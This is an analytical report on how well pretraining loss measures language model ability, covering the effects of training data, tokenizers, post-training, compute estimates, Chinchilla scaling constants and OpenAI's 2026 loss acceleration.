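Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested what shifts the curve that links one loss to another, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). They changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the new models still fell on the old curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer usually made only a minor difference once the losses were converted to bits per byte. Model size, context length and training settings had a negligible effect.

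Architecture also had little effect, although the two designs tested, Llama and Mamba, handle earlier text in very different ways. Across six pairs of models, replacing Mamba with Llama changed the average loss on the question sets by 0.02 to 0.18. Changing the training data changed it by up to 0.87, as the table above shows.

The study has some limits. One group of public models did not fit the usual tokenizer pattern, possibly because they used the same parameters to read tokens as to predict them. The researchers trained only small models themselves and compared contexts of at most 3,076 tokens. Training a frontier model could also involve methods that none of these models used.

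If the result holds for larger models, two models trained on the same data to the same loss should be about equally good at most tasks. That would support using loss to track one company's progress, but only while its training data stays the same. Companies revise their data between generations, so a company's older and newer models may perform differently on tasks at the same loss.

Public models trained on different data provide more encouraging evidence than the small experiments do. Huang and colleagues tested about 30 public models in 2024, and compression tracked benchmark scores closely even though the developers had used different training data. Any shifts caused by training data can't have been large compared with the range of ability in that sample, though they could still matter between close competitors. However, public models draw heavily on the same web pages, and a dataset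 made only of code is more extreme than a general-purpose developer would choose. Ivanov's finding that different test mixtures gave similar results concerns the text used for testing, so it doesn't show whether training data matters.

### How much comes from better data

Data also seems to account for much of the progress in pretraining. Researchers who combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 estimated that better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. By that estimate, a model trained on the 2025 dataset needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same benchmark score as one trained on the 2019 dataset.

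The experimenters did not compare the models by loss because the models were trained on different datasets. Any test text would have resembled some of those datasets more than others, so part of any difference in loss would have come from that resemblance rather than from the ability they wanted to measure.

Using benchmarks made the results noisier, because scores vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The experimenters therefore trained at least three copies of each model for their main curves. They trained only one copy for each combination in the full grid of seven recipes and seven datasets, so a single lucky run could affect the result for any one combination. Benchmarks also favour some data over others. The Pile did much worse than the 2019 dataset of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, probably because the Pile's patents, court opinions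 and medical papers were little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

Better data can also lower the loss on a shared text, so a twelvefold gain in efficiency doesn't in itself make loss misleading. The gain does suggest that developers have strong reasons to keep changing their data, the part of training that shifts the loss curve most.

The estimate may not hold for frontier models. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that some laws use to define a frontier model. Careful filtering helps a small model more, because it has little capacity to spare for poor text. Better recipes may also have mattered mostly because they made very large runs possible, which an experiment on small runs can't measure. Most of the datasets were drawn from the same web crawl, and the experiment left out synthetic text and text bought from experts, where the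 leading companies may differ most.

### Code, mathematics and synthetic text

The clearest test would be to vary the share of code, mathematics or synthetic text in training, then measure each model's loss on ordinary web text and its reasoning scores. Three recent studies of such mixtures each cover only part of this test.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on web pages, synthetic text and mixtures of the two, then measured their loss on the same collection of English prose. One kind of synthetic text consisted of web pages that an AI model had rephrased. Given enough data, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was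 no faster than training only on web pages.

The other kind consisted of textbook chapters that an AI model wrote from scratch. Models trained only on these had a notably higher loss on ordinary prose. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, credit such text with improving reasoning. If that is right, a model trained on a lot of it could reason better than another model despite having a higher loss. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no benchmarks, so their results can't confirm this.

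In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning directly. They removed all standalone program code from a 10-trillion-token collection but kept pages that mix code with explanation, and they increased the other text to keep the amount of training the same. The model trained with standalone code averaged 14.38% lower on mathematics benchmarks than the one trained without it, but it was much better at programming.

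They also remark that code often lowers the training loss. So a developer that adds code may report a lower loss for a model that has become worse at mathematics. Some of that drop would occur because code is easier to predict, and measuring the loss on a fixed test text would remove this part. But if the fixed text were code, like OpenAI's, the loss would probably still fall, because it would reflect the model's improvement in programming but not its decline in mathematics.

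The decline is less certain than it appears from the headline figure. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, and all four scored higher on mathematics overall without code, by 1.3 to 5.0 points. But results on individual benchmarks varied. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, code lowered the main model's score by 47% but raised the scores of all four other models.

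Another experiment kept the total amount of mathematics fixed and replaced some of it with text laid out in explicit steps. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56%, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. Two developers could therefore truthfully report the same share of mathematics in their data and have models that reason very differently.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, varied the balance between mathematical web pages and synthetic worked solutions. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each, then measured the loss on solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss was 1.785 with no worked solutions in the training text and fell to 1.608 when they made up 20% of it. The loss rose at higher shares, reaching 7.513 when the model trained only on worked solutions.

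That last model had a training loss of only 0.2, but it had seen the same 277 million tokens about 36 times and had largely memorised them. Measuring loss on held-out text, as OpenAI does, avoids this problem. A more useful pair for comparing developers is the model trained on no worked solutions and the one trained on 50%, whose GSM8K losses were nearly equal at 1.785 and 1.768. If one could solve many more problems than the other, that would be good evidence that the mixture changes what a loss is worth, but the study doesn't report how many problems each model solved.

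### Equal loss on the same data

Models with equal loss can differ in ability even when they were trained on the same data, as Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used simplified text generated by known rules, so they could calculate the irreducible loss exactly and train models until their loss was close to it. The models were trained to fill in missing words, as was common at the time, rather than to predict the next word.

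Two of these models had losses of 3.204 and 3.206, just above the floor of 3.196. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recover sentence structure from each model's internal representations. It scored 89.9% on the first model and 83.1% on the second. The researchers had deliberately trained the second model with an extra objective meant to harm this kind of performance without changing the loss, so the result shows that such a gap is possible, but ordinary training may produce a smaller one.

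Ordinary choices of model size and training length mattered too. At almost the same loss, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones, depending on the dataset. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped improving. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which gradually moves a model towards parameter values where small changes hardly affect the loss. Models with such values did better on the tasks.

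This seems to conflict with Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that model size hardly matters at a given loss, and with a similar result from Du and colleagues. The results probably differ because some of the models were closer to the lowest possible loss. When a model is far from that minimum, learning something useful usually also improves its predictions, so its loss falls. Near the minimum, the loss can barely fall, but the model's internal representations can still improve.

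In 2022, Liu and colleagues considered it too expensive to get that close to the floor on real text. Nobody knows whether the leading companies' models are that close now, because the floor for their test texts is unknown. If they are, equal losses will become weaker evidence of equal ability as models improve.

### What calibration would require

Supporters of a shared measure can reply that training data affects loss in a regular way, which an evaluator could measure and correct for. Brandfonbrener and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They adapted a scaling law from one dataset to another using only eight small models. When the new dataset was code, the adapted law explained 98.6% of the variation in loss among all 88 models, almost as much as a law fitted to all 88. A law fitted to the eight models alone explained 45%.

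Predicting task loss was harder for much larger models, which used about 20 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit. The best method had an average error of 1.2% on HellaSwag, but 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Astra's loss differs from that of OpenAI's unreleased November model by only about 4%, so a 10% error would be too large to tell which of two such models was ahead.

Calibrating a closed developer's loss would require more than the loss itself. An evaluator would need:

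- several smaller base models trained on the same mixture as the large one, or at least checkpoints from its training
- the number of parameters and training tokens for each, to estimate the floors
- permission to run all of them on the common text and on a set of tasks.

Embedded evaluators could do this work inside the company and release only the corrected loss, so the developer would not have to publish the rest. Training eight tiny models would take almost no compute, but the method has been tested only up to a twentyfold increase in compute. To stay within that range for a run of 10^26 operations, the largest of the smaller models would need about 5 × 10^24 operations. A developer may already have trained such a model while preparing for the large run.

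The smaller models would also have to follow the same training schedule. Huang, Zhang and colleagues kept worked solutions at 20% of all training text but varied when they appeared in training. The GSM8K loss was 1.744 when the solutions were spread over the whole run and 2.411 when they were saved for the last fifth. A developer that adds its best mathematical text near the end of training would have to do the same in the smaller runs, and repeat the calibration whenever it changed its data.

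Estimates of the irreducible loss, or floor, would remain a weak point. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of this floor cause many of their failed predictions. Kang and colleagues project that training on synthetic textbooks alone would eventually reach a lower floor than training on web pages alone, even though the textbook models they trained had a notably higher loss. The projection may be right, but it depends on the two loss curves crossing at a scale far beyond their experiments.

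To correct the loss for training data, an evaluator also needs a separate measure of ability, which in practice means benchmarks. Small models fail almost all the tasks that matter for a safety limit, so the evaluator would have to use their loss on the correct answers instead. But a model can assign a fairly high probability to a correct answer without being able to produce it. A limit calibrated this way would depend on the choice of benchmarks, as an index does, although the evaluator could apply it before post-training began.

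## Models with equal loss and unequal ability after post-training

Even if pretraining loss were perfectly corrected for tokenizer, test text and training data, it would describe only the base model. Customers use the finished model and benchmarks test it, and post-training can greatly change its abilities without changing the recorded loss. If a developer makes three products from one base model, all three have the same pretraining loss, even if their abilities differ.

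A loss test also doesn't measure how well a model recovers from its own mistakes, which matters in long tasks. In the test, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. When the model performs a task, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the model gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The model will succeed about 36% of the time. If reinforcement learning teaches it to notice and repair half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to about 61%, though it may be no better at predicting other people's code.

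### The published cases

Kaplan's examples come from both companies. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them, with each company's losses on its own test.

| Finished model | Loss of its base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

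OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although its base model's loss is only 0.002 lower. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. If the two versions of the index have similar scales, 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower, but scored only 10 points higher. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 through pretraining alone, and it did not reach that loss until after GPT-5.5. Two models are far too few to establish a rate, but the calculation gives some idea of how much post-training contributed to o3.

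These comparisons are all within one company, so differences between developers' tokenizers or test texts can't explain the results. Differences between the base models themselves are harder to rule out. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, in a family tree that the company keeps secret. The project's best guess is that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are recent base models, and that o1 is the product of further training in reasoning.

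GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as we'd expect if they shared a base model. o3's loss is slightly lower, possibly because OpenAI trained its base model a little further or started from a different one. The three Sonnets may share a base model too, but equal losses don't prove it.

If o3 had a new base model trained on better data, some of its 22-point gain could come from pretraining improvements that the loss on OpenAI's code did not reflect. But with or without a new base model, models with nearly equal losses had very different abilities, which is a problem for anyone inferring ability from loss.

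### Test settings and written reasoning

The scores also depend on how Anthropic ran the tests. Anthropic ran only Claude at its best internal settings, so the table is a poor guide to whether o3 was really 8.5 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference in settings matters less when comparing models from one company. Anthropic's scores for the four OpenAI models are also close to Epoch AI's, so unusual settings probably did not produce most of a 22-point gap.

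Differences in how much computation the finished models used per question also complicate the comparison. GPT-4o answers almost immediately, while o1 and o3 first write out long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model that could do this, which may explain why it scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor, while Claude 3.6 scored only 2.9 points higher than its own.

Tools can raise scores further. In its announcement of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that o3 with tools solved 98.4% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, on the first attempt. OpenAI cautions against comparing o4-mini's similar result with results from models without tools. Raschka treats the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, as a third contributor to performance after pretraining and post-training, but pretraining loss does not measure the harness's effect.

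Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains that these contributions are hard to separate because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and long written reasoning within the same few months. On three of the four measures studied, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

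The exception was WeirdML V2, where progress did not speed up. This set of programming problems gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the correct ones. Post-training may have improved performance much less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

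Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, think written reasoning may also explain why neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they propose that a model's score depends on its base model's loss and on how effectively it uses many output tokens, and that the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models.

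On this account, OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 improved mainly by making better use of long answers, while the 2026 models' gains came more from better base models. An index that doesn't limit output length could then rise steadily over all three years. The researchers present this as a possible explanation, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. It fits OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A more direct test would score all the models under several fixed limits on output length. If the researchers are right, scores under the tightest limit should follow loss most closely.

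### Does a better base model help reinforcement learning?

Those who defend loss as a measure of ability can accept all of these cases and still agree with Pachocki that post-training mostly makes use of what pretraining provides. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow quotes Dario Amodei making a similar point, that models were scaled up because they "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an early form of post-training. tmychow adds that in open-source projects, reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute.

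Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. For example, if a model solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts, it has a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 47%, and at 5% it is 96%. A modest improvement in the base model could therefore make many more problems useful for training.

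Released models are weak evidence for this, because newer ones usually have both a better base model and better post-training. A reader commenting on tmychow's post adds that post-training may also have become more focused on the benchmarks in question, and that it is very hard to know without access to the base models.

Researchers do have that access for open-weight models. The close fit that Ivanov found for 19 of them is good evidence that base-model loss is informative about results after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much of the relationship is causal. A developer with more money and better researchers can build a better base model and also do better post-training. Some of the benefit of that post-training would then look like an effect of lower loss in the fitted line.

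Ivanov's sample also leaves out the period when post-training changed most, because it includes only reasoning models released since January 2025. At a fixed loss, scores in the sample rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, whereas o3, released about eleven months after GPT-4o, scored 22 points higher. The difference is probably due in part to Kaplan choosing striking examples. Kaplan's comparisons also start with models from before the change, so they include the one-off jump. A forecaster who relies on Ivanov's line assumes that no similar jump is coming.

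A controlled experiment would take several base models with different losses on the same text, train them all with reinforcement learning on the same tasks with the same compute, and then repeat this with more reinforcement learning. If all the models gained equally, their ranking by loss would still hold. If the better base models gained more, small differences in loss would matter more. If the weaker ones caught up, a developer could make up for a worse loss by spending more on post-training.

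OpenAI appears to have made that trade with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was still the stronger model. This is only one case, and compute isn't the same as loss, but it suggests that improving the base model is not always the quickest way to improve the finished model.

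### Lower bound, average or ceiling

Ivanov's line estimates the average score that developers reached with a given base-model loss at a given date. Some of the 19 models scored higher and some lower. The average is useful to a forecaster who knows nothing else about a developer, but a developer with unusually good post-training could score well above it.

Kaplan says only that loss *tends* to give a lower bound. The qualification is necessary because poor post-training can waste a good base model. Nemotron 3 Ultra may be an example, since the finished model did much worse on Magic's competition problems than its base model's loss on worked mathematics suggested. The bound is more plausible if it describes what competent post-training could achieve. GPT-4.5 fits that reading, because it scored 10 points above GPT-4o even though OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length.

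This evidence doesn't support using loss as a ceiling on ability. GPT-4o scored 127 in May 2024 with a base-model loss of about 0.90. By April 2025, o3 had reached 149 with almost the same loss, so GPT-4o's score would have been too low an estimate of what a base model with that loss could do. A real ceiling would have to allow for the best post-training anyone might later apply, including methods nobody has invented yet.

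机器之心 reports that Kaplan also warned that, under a limit on pretraining, developers might add ordinary next-token prediction to the reinforcement-learning stage. The model would then keep learning from text after the developer had recorded its loss, so the official figure would understate even the final model's ability to predict text.

### A perfect test of two developers

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic ran their base models on the same unseen text with the same context, both scored 0.20 bits per byte, and an evaluator corrected both results for differences in training data. The finished models could still differ in ability as much as GPT-4o and o3 did, because the test would measure the models before post-training.

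Developers may make the same post-training advances at different times. In a breakdown of ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both increases came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, an OpenAI model in early 2025 would probably have been stronger after post-training than an Anthropic model with the same pretraining loss.

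The scores are sparse and noisy. The popular explanation for Anthropic's later acceleration is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up its research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also a slight problem for nostalgebraist's account, because it had already gained 7.6 points at an unchanged loss by February 2025. Anthropic may have been benefiting substantially from reasoning training well before its overall trend changed.

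An evaluator could also try to correct for post-training by measuring how far a developer's previous finished models scored above or below what their losses predicted. That correction would have been badly wrong for OpenAI between GPT-4o and o1, when the company's post-training changed most. To learn the right correction for a new model, the evaluator would have to test it after post-training, when loss could no longer provide an early warning.

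## How outside forecasters infer loss from compute estimates

Because outsiders have no loss figure for most leading models, not even a flawed one, they estimate the loss from each model's likely training compute. Some then estimate the model's abilities from that loss.

### Losses that developers have published

Before November 2026, closed developers had released very little about loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an exception, describes how OpenAI used smaller runs, with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code. The prediction worked because OpenAI had trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4. Outsiders don't have those small models, so they have to use a formula that somebody else fitted to different models.

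Google has not released a curve like OpenAI's or Anthropic's for its Gemini models. Mowshowitz called on it to publish one, and 机器之心 reports that others did the same after Anthropic's post. Google was more open in 2022, when its subsidiary DeepMind reported how well Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, predicted each kind of text in The Pile.

Meta, an open-weight developer, included training-loss curves in its *Llama 2* paper (2023). The curves are of limited use for comparisons because they come from Meta's own data mixture, but anyone can download the base models and measure their loss on another text. This works only when a developer releases the base model as well as the finished one, so Ivanov had to leave out reasoning models whose base models were not available.

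### Estimating training compute

Forecasters usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves (utilisation) and the length of the run.

Suppose a company trained a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation was 40%. The run used about 6.9 × 10^25 operations. But an outsider may know only that there were between 15,000 and 30,000 chips, that training lasted between 60 and 120 days, and that utilisation is normally between 30% and 50%. The outsider's estimate could then be anywhere from 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, almost a sevenfold range.

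Forecasters can use a leaked budget in the same way. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^25 operations at the same speed and utilisation. If the budget also covered experiments and failed runs, this estimate is too high for the final run. The price of using the finished model hints at its size, since larger models cost more to run, but the price also includes a profit margin that outsiders don't know.

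DeepSeek published enough about an older model for outsiders to test the method. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

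An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have had to guess how fast the chips ran. An H800 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the heavy computation. An outsider who assumed the 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation would estimate 7.6 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the true figure, even with the exact chip-hours.

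### Turning compute into loss

Forecasters next split the compute between model size and training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so at that ratio C is about 120N². A run of 10^25 operations would then train a model with about 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens.

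Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the constants in the scaling law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For the run of 10^25 operations, the three terms are 1.69, 0.05 and 0.11, so the predicted loss is 1.85 nats per token.

These constants are disputed. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. They also found the reported confidence intervals implausibly narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their fit gives an irreducible loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69, with A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

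The table applies both sets of constants at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.77 | 1.86 |

Confusing a run of 10^25 operations with one of 10^26 changes the predicted loss by only 0.05, or 0.03 with the newer constants. Using the wrong set of constants changes it more, by almost 0.08 at 10^26 operations. For that run, the older formula predicts a loss slightly below the newer formula's irreducible loss, a limit that no amount of compute could reach.

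Token length matters even more. If a developer's tokens are 5% longer than those behind the formula, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.94 instead of 1.85, a difference of 0.09. Across the whole table, compute grows a thousandfold, but the loss falls by only 0.15 with the 2022 constants. Tokens about 8% longer would cancel that entire drop.

The split between parameters and tokens has less effect, as long as the model uses all its parameters for every token. Using 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 changes the predicted loss at 10^25 FLOP by less than 0.01 with either set of constants. This helps forecasters because developers often use ratios other than 20. For Llama 3, Meta estimated from small runs that about 41 tokens per parameter would be best for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

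The formula is harder to apply to models that use only some of their parameters at a time, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that use all of them. For DeepSeek-V3, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.88 if N is the 37 billion parameters in use and 1.81 if N is all 671 billion. Neither choice of N is clearly right, and the gap of almost 0.07 is larger than the effect of a tenfold error in compute.

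All the constants are also specific to DeepMind's training text, its tokenizer with about 32,000 entries, and its 2022 training recipe. OpenAI measured something else, so its chart can show a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, less than half the formula's supposed minimum of 1.69. To use the formula for OpenAI, a forecaster has to refit it to OpenAI's losses, which was impossible before November 2026 and is still difficult without knowing how much compute each model used.

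### What an inferred loss can add

The last step is to relate loss to ability. Meta did this for Llama 3 before training its largest model. It used compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, then used that loss to predict accuracy. The forecast for a set of school science questions was only slightly below the final result, even though Meta had extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute. Meta could measure the losses of its own smaller models, and it also used its older Llama 2 models to relate loss to accuracy.

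Fitting ability to loss instead of compute helps much less when an outsider infers every loss from compute. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the formula turns each amount of compute into exactly one loss, so fitting ability to those losses is the same as fitting it to compute with the horizontal axis rescaled. If two companies use equal compute, the method gives them equal losses, even if one has a far better recipe. The main advantage Pachocki claims for loss over compute is that it reflects a better recipe, and a loss estimated from compute does not.

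Ivanov avoids the problem by measuring the base models' losses directly. The study's formula can account for differences in recipe because the measured losses already reflect them. A forecaster who used the same formula with a loss derived from the Chinchilla constants would get a misleading result.

### Anthropic's statement about its compute

Anthropic has given outsiders a rough check on their compute estimates. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many used far fewer and that people often overestimate how much compute they used, according to 机器之心.

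In the same account, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on the pace of its own research. Compute would still matter a great deal because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's statement reveals the direction of the error but not its size, because Anthropic did not give a figure for each model. Suppose outsiders estimate that a model used 5 × 10^26 operations when it used 5 × 10^25. With the 2022 constants, they would predict a loss of 1.78 instead of 1.82. But if Anthropic's recipe is much better than DeepMind's was in 2022, the true loss on DeepMind's test would also be below 1.82. Overestimating the compute and underestimating the recipe could then cancel out,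 so a forecaster would get the loss roughly right but badly misjudge how Anthropic had achieved it.

Forecasters can easily overestimate a model's compute if they judge it partly by how capable the model is. A developer with an unusually good recipe will then appear to have used unusually large runs. Such errors also matter for laws that use compute to define large developers. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that laws should lower this threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

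### Adjusting for better recipes

Forecasters can try to correct an old scaling law by using "effective compute", the amount of compute that the old recipe would have needed to match the new one. If the new recipe is ten times as efficient, a run of 10^25 operations goes into the formula as 10^26.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 language model evaluations published between 2012 and 2023, which used two standard sets of text, WikiText and Penn Treebank.

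The results of such a study depend on how it handles tokenizers. Researchers usually report perplexity on these texts per word, which removes most of the tokenizer's effect because every model predicts the same number of words. Mistaking per-word perplexity for per-token perplexity would be a serious error. A perplexity of 20 per word is a loss of 3.0 nats per word, but if a tokenizer splits the average word into 1.2 tokens, the same result is a perplexity of only about 12 per token. Text preparation and context length also differed between the original papers, so some noise remains in the per-word figures.

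If the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months, efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Over the four years after Chinchilla, the gain is 64-fold, with a confidence interval from about 11-fold to almost 800-fold, a factor of 70. For a run that actually used 5 × 10^25 operations, applying this range to the 2022 constants gives a loss between 1.74 and 1.78, compared with 1.82 without the correction. The correction therefore changes the estimated loss about as much as a tenfold error in compute would, or more.

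Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress when they combined recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. If the 12-fold gain from data and the 3.7-fold gain from recipes multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is within Ho and colleagues' interval but near its lower end. Patel and Han measured efficiency by benchmark scores, at a much smaller scale than frontier training and over a different period, so the two estimates need not agree.

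Forecasters who apply a single industry-wide rate also assume that every company improves at the same pace. An average rate can't show whether one company has pulled ahead, which is what outsiders most want to know.

### OpenAI's acceleration

OpenAI's curve gave outsiders a rare chance to check a smooth forecast against measured losses, and the losses did not follow a smooth trend. In Cotra and Denain's fit, the yearly drop in loss rises from 0.022 to 0.156 in February 2026. They estimated a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break from at most 13 models, and the second slope covers only about nine months. According to Techkoll, METR's range of four to ten times for the speedup comes from fitting the trend in different ways. Even a fourfold speedup would be a sharp acceleration.

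If compute grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law with fixed constants predicts that loss will fall by less each year. With the 2022 constants, going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations lowers the loss by 0.066, the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.047, and the one after that lowers it by 0.033.

Under this formula, more compute alone could not have produced a sevenfold acceleration from steady growth. At 10^25 operations, a fivefold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.035. Seven times that drop would be about 0.24, but the model's loss is only 0.16 above the irreducible loss.

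OpenAI must therefore have departed from steady compute growth with a fixed recipe, unless the bend comes from the measurement. It may have increased its compute abruptly after a long pause, improved its recipe, or changed its data in a way that especially helped with code. A chart of loss against date can't show which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If old and new models fell on one smooth curve, extra compute would explain the bend. If the new models fell well below the old models' curve, OpenAI would have found a better recipe or better data, and losses on ordinary prose would help show whether the gain was specific to code.

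#### A backlog instead of a new pace

gw thinks METR's analysis should have considered that OpenAI was catching up on a backlog of research and unused computing power. In this view, people did the research at an ordinary pace, and nothing about the bend requires AI to have sped it up. gw also complains that many readers will see the striking main chart and never reach the details.

The dates fit. gw dates Spud, the model that combined the accumulated research, to around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. Astra's pretraining seems to have followed within five or six months. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to scale up a few times, especially if the runs overlapped.

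Earlier evidence for the long pause comes from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), which cites reports that developers had found pretraining disappointing or hard to scale up. People mostly blamed a shortage of good data. Redwood Research thought the public evidence was also consistent with low returns from more pretraining on data of reasonable quality, and noted that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute.

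If gw is right, the sevenfold figure compares a period of catching up with a period when OpenAI was stuck. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.23 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and Astra in November 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that. METR's later comparison with Anthropic is consistent with this. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's acceleration looks less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

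Whether the backlog was large enough depends on OpenAI's irreducible loss, which nobody knows. The table shows how much more effective compute OpenAI would have needed to get from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to Astra's 0.761 if a tenfold increase removes 29% of the reducible loss, as the 2022 constants imply at this scale.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | About 6-fold |
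| 0.60 | About 40-fold |
| 0.70 | About 1,200-fold |

Two years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate would make training eight times as efficient. With five times as much compute as well, effective compute would rise 40-fold, which is more than enough for gw's explanation if the irreducible loss is 0.60 or lower. At 0.70, the explanation would require a far more unusual increase. The rate of improvement comes from other models and another text, so the calculation isn't conclusive, but it shows why outsiders can't judge from the losses alone how surprising the bend is.

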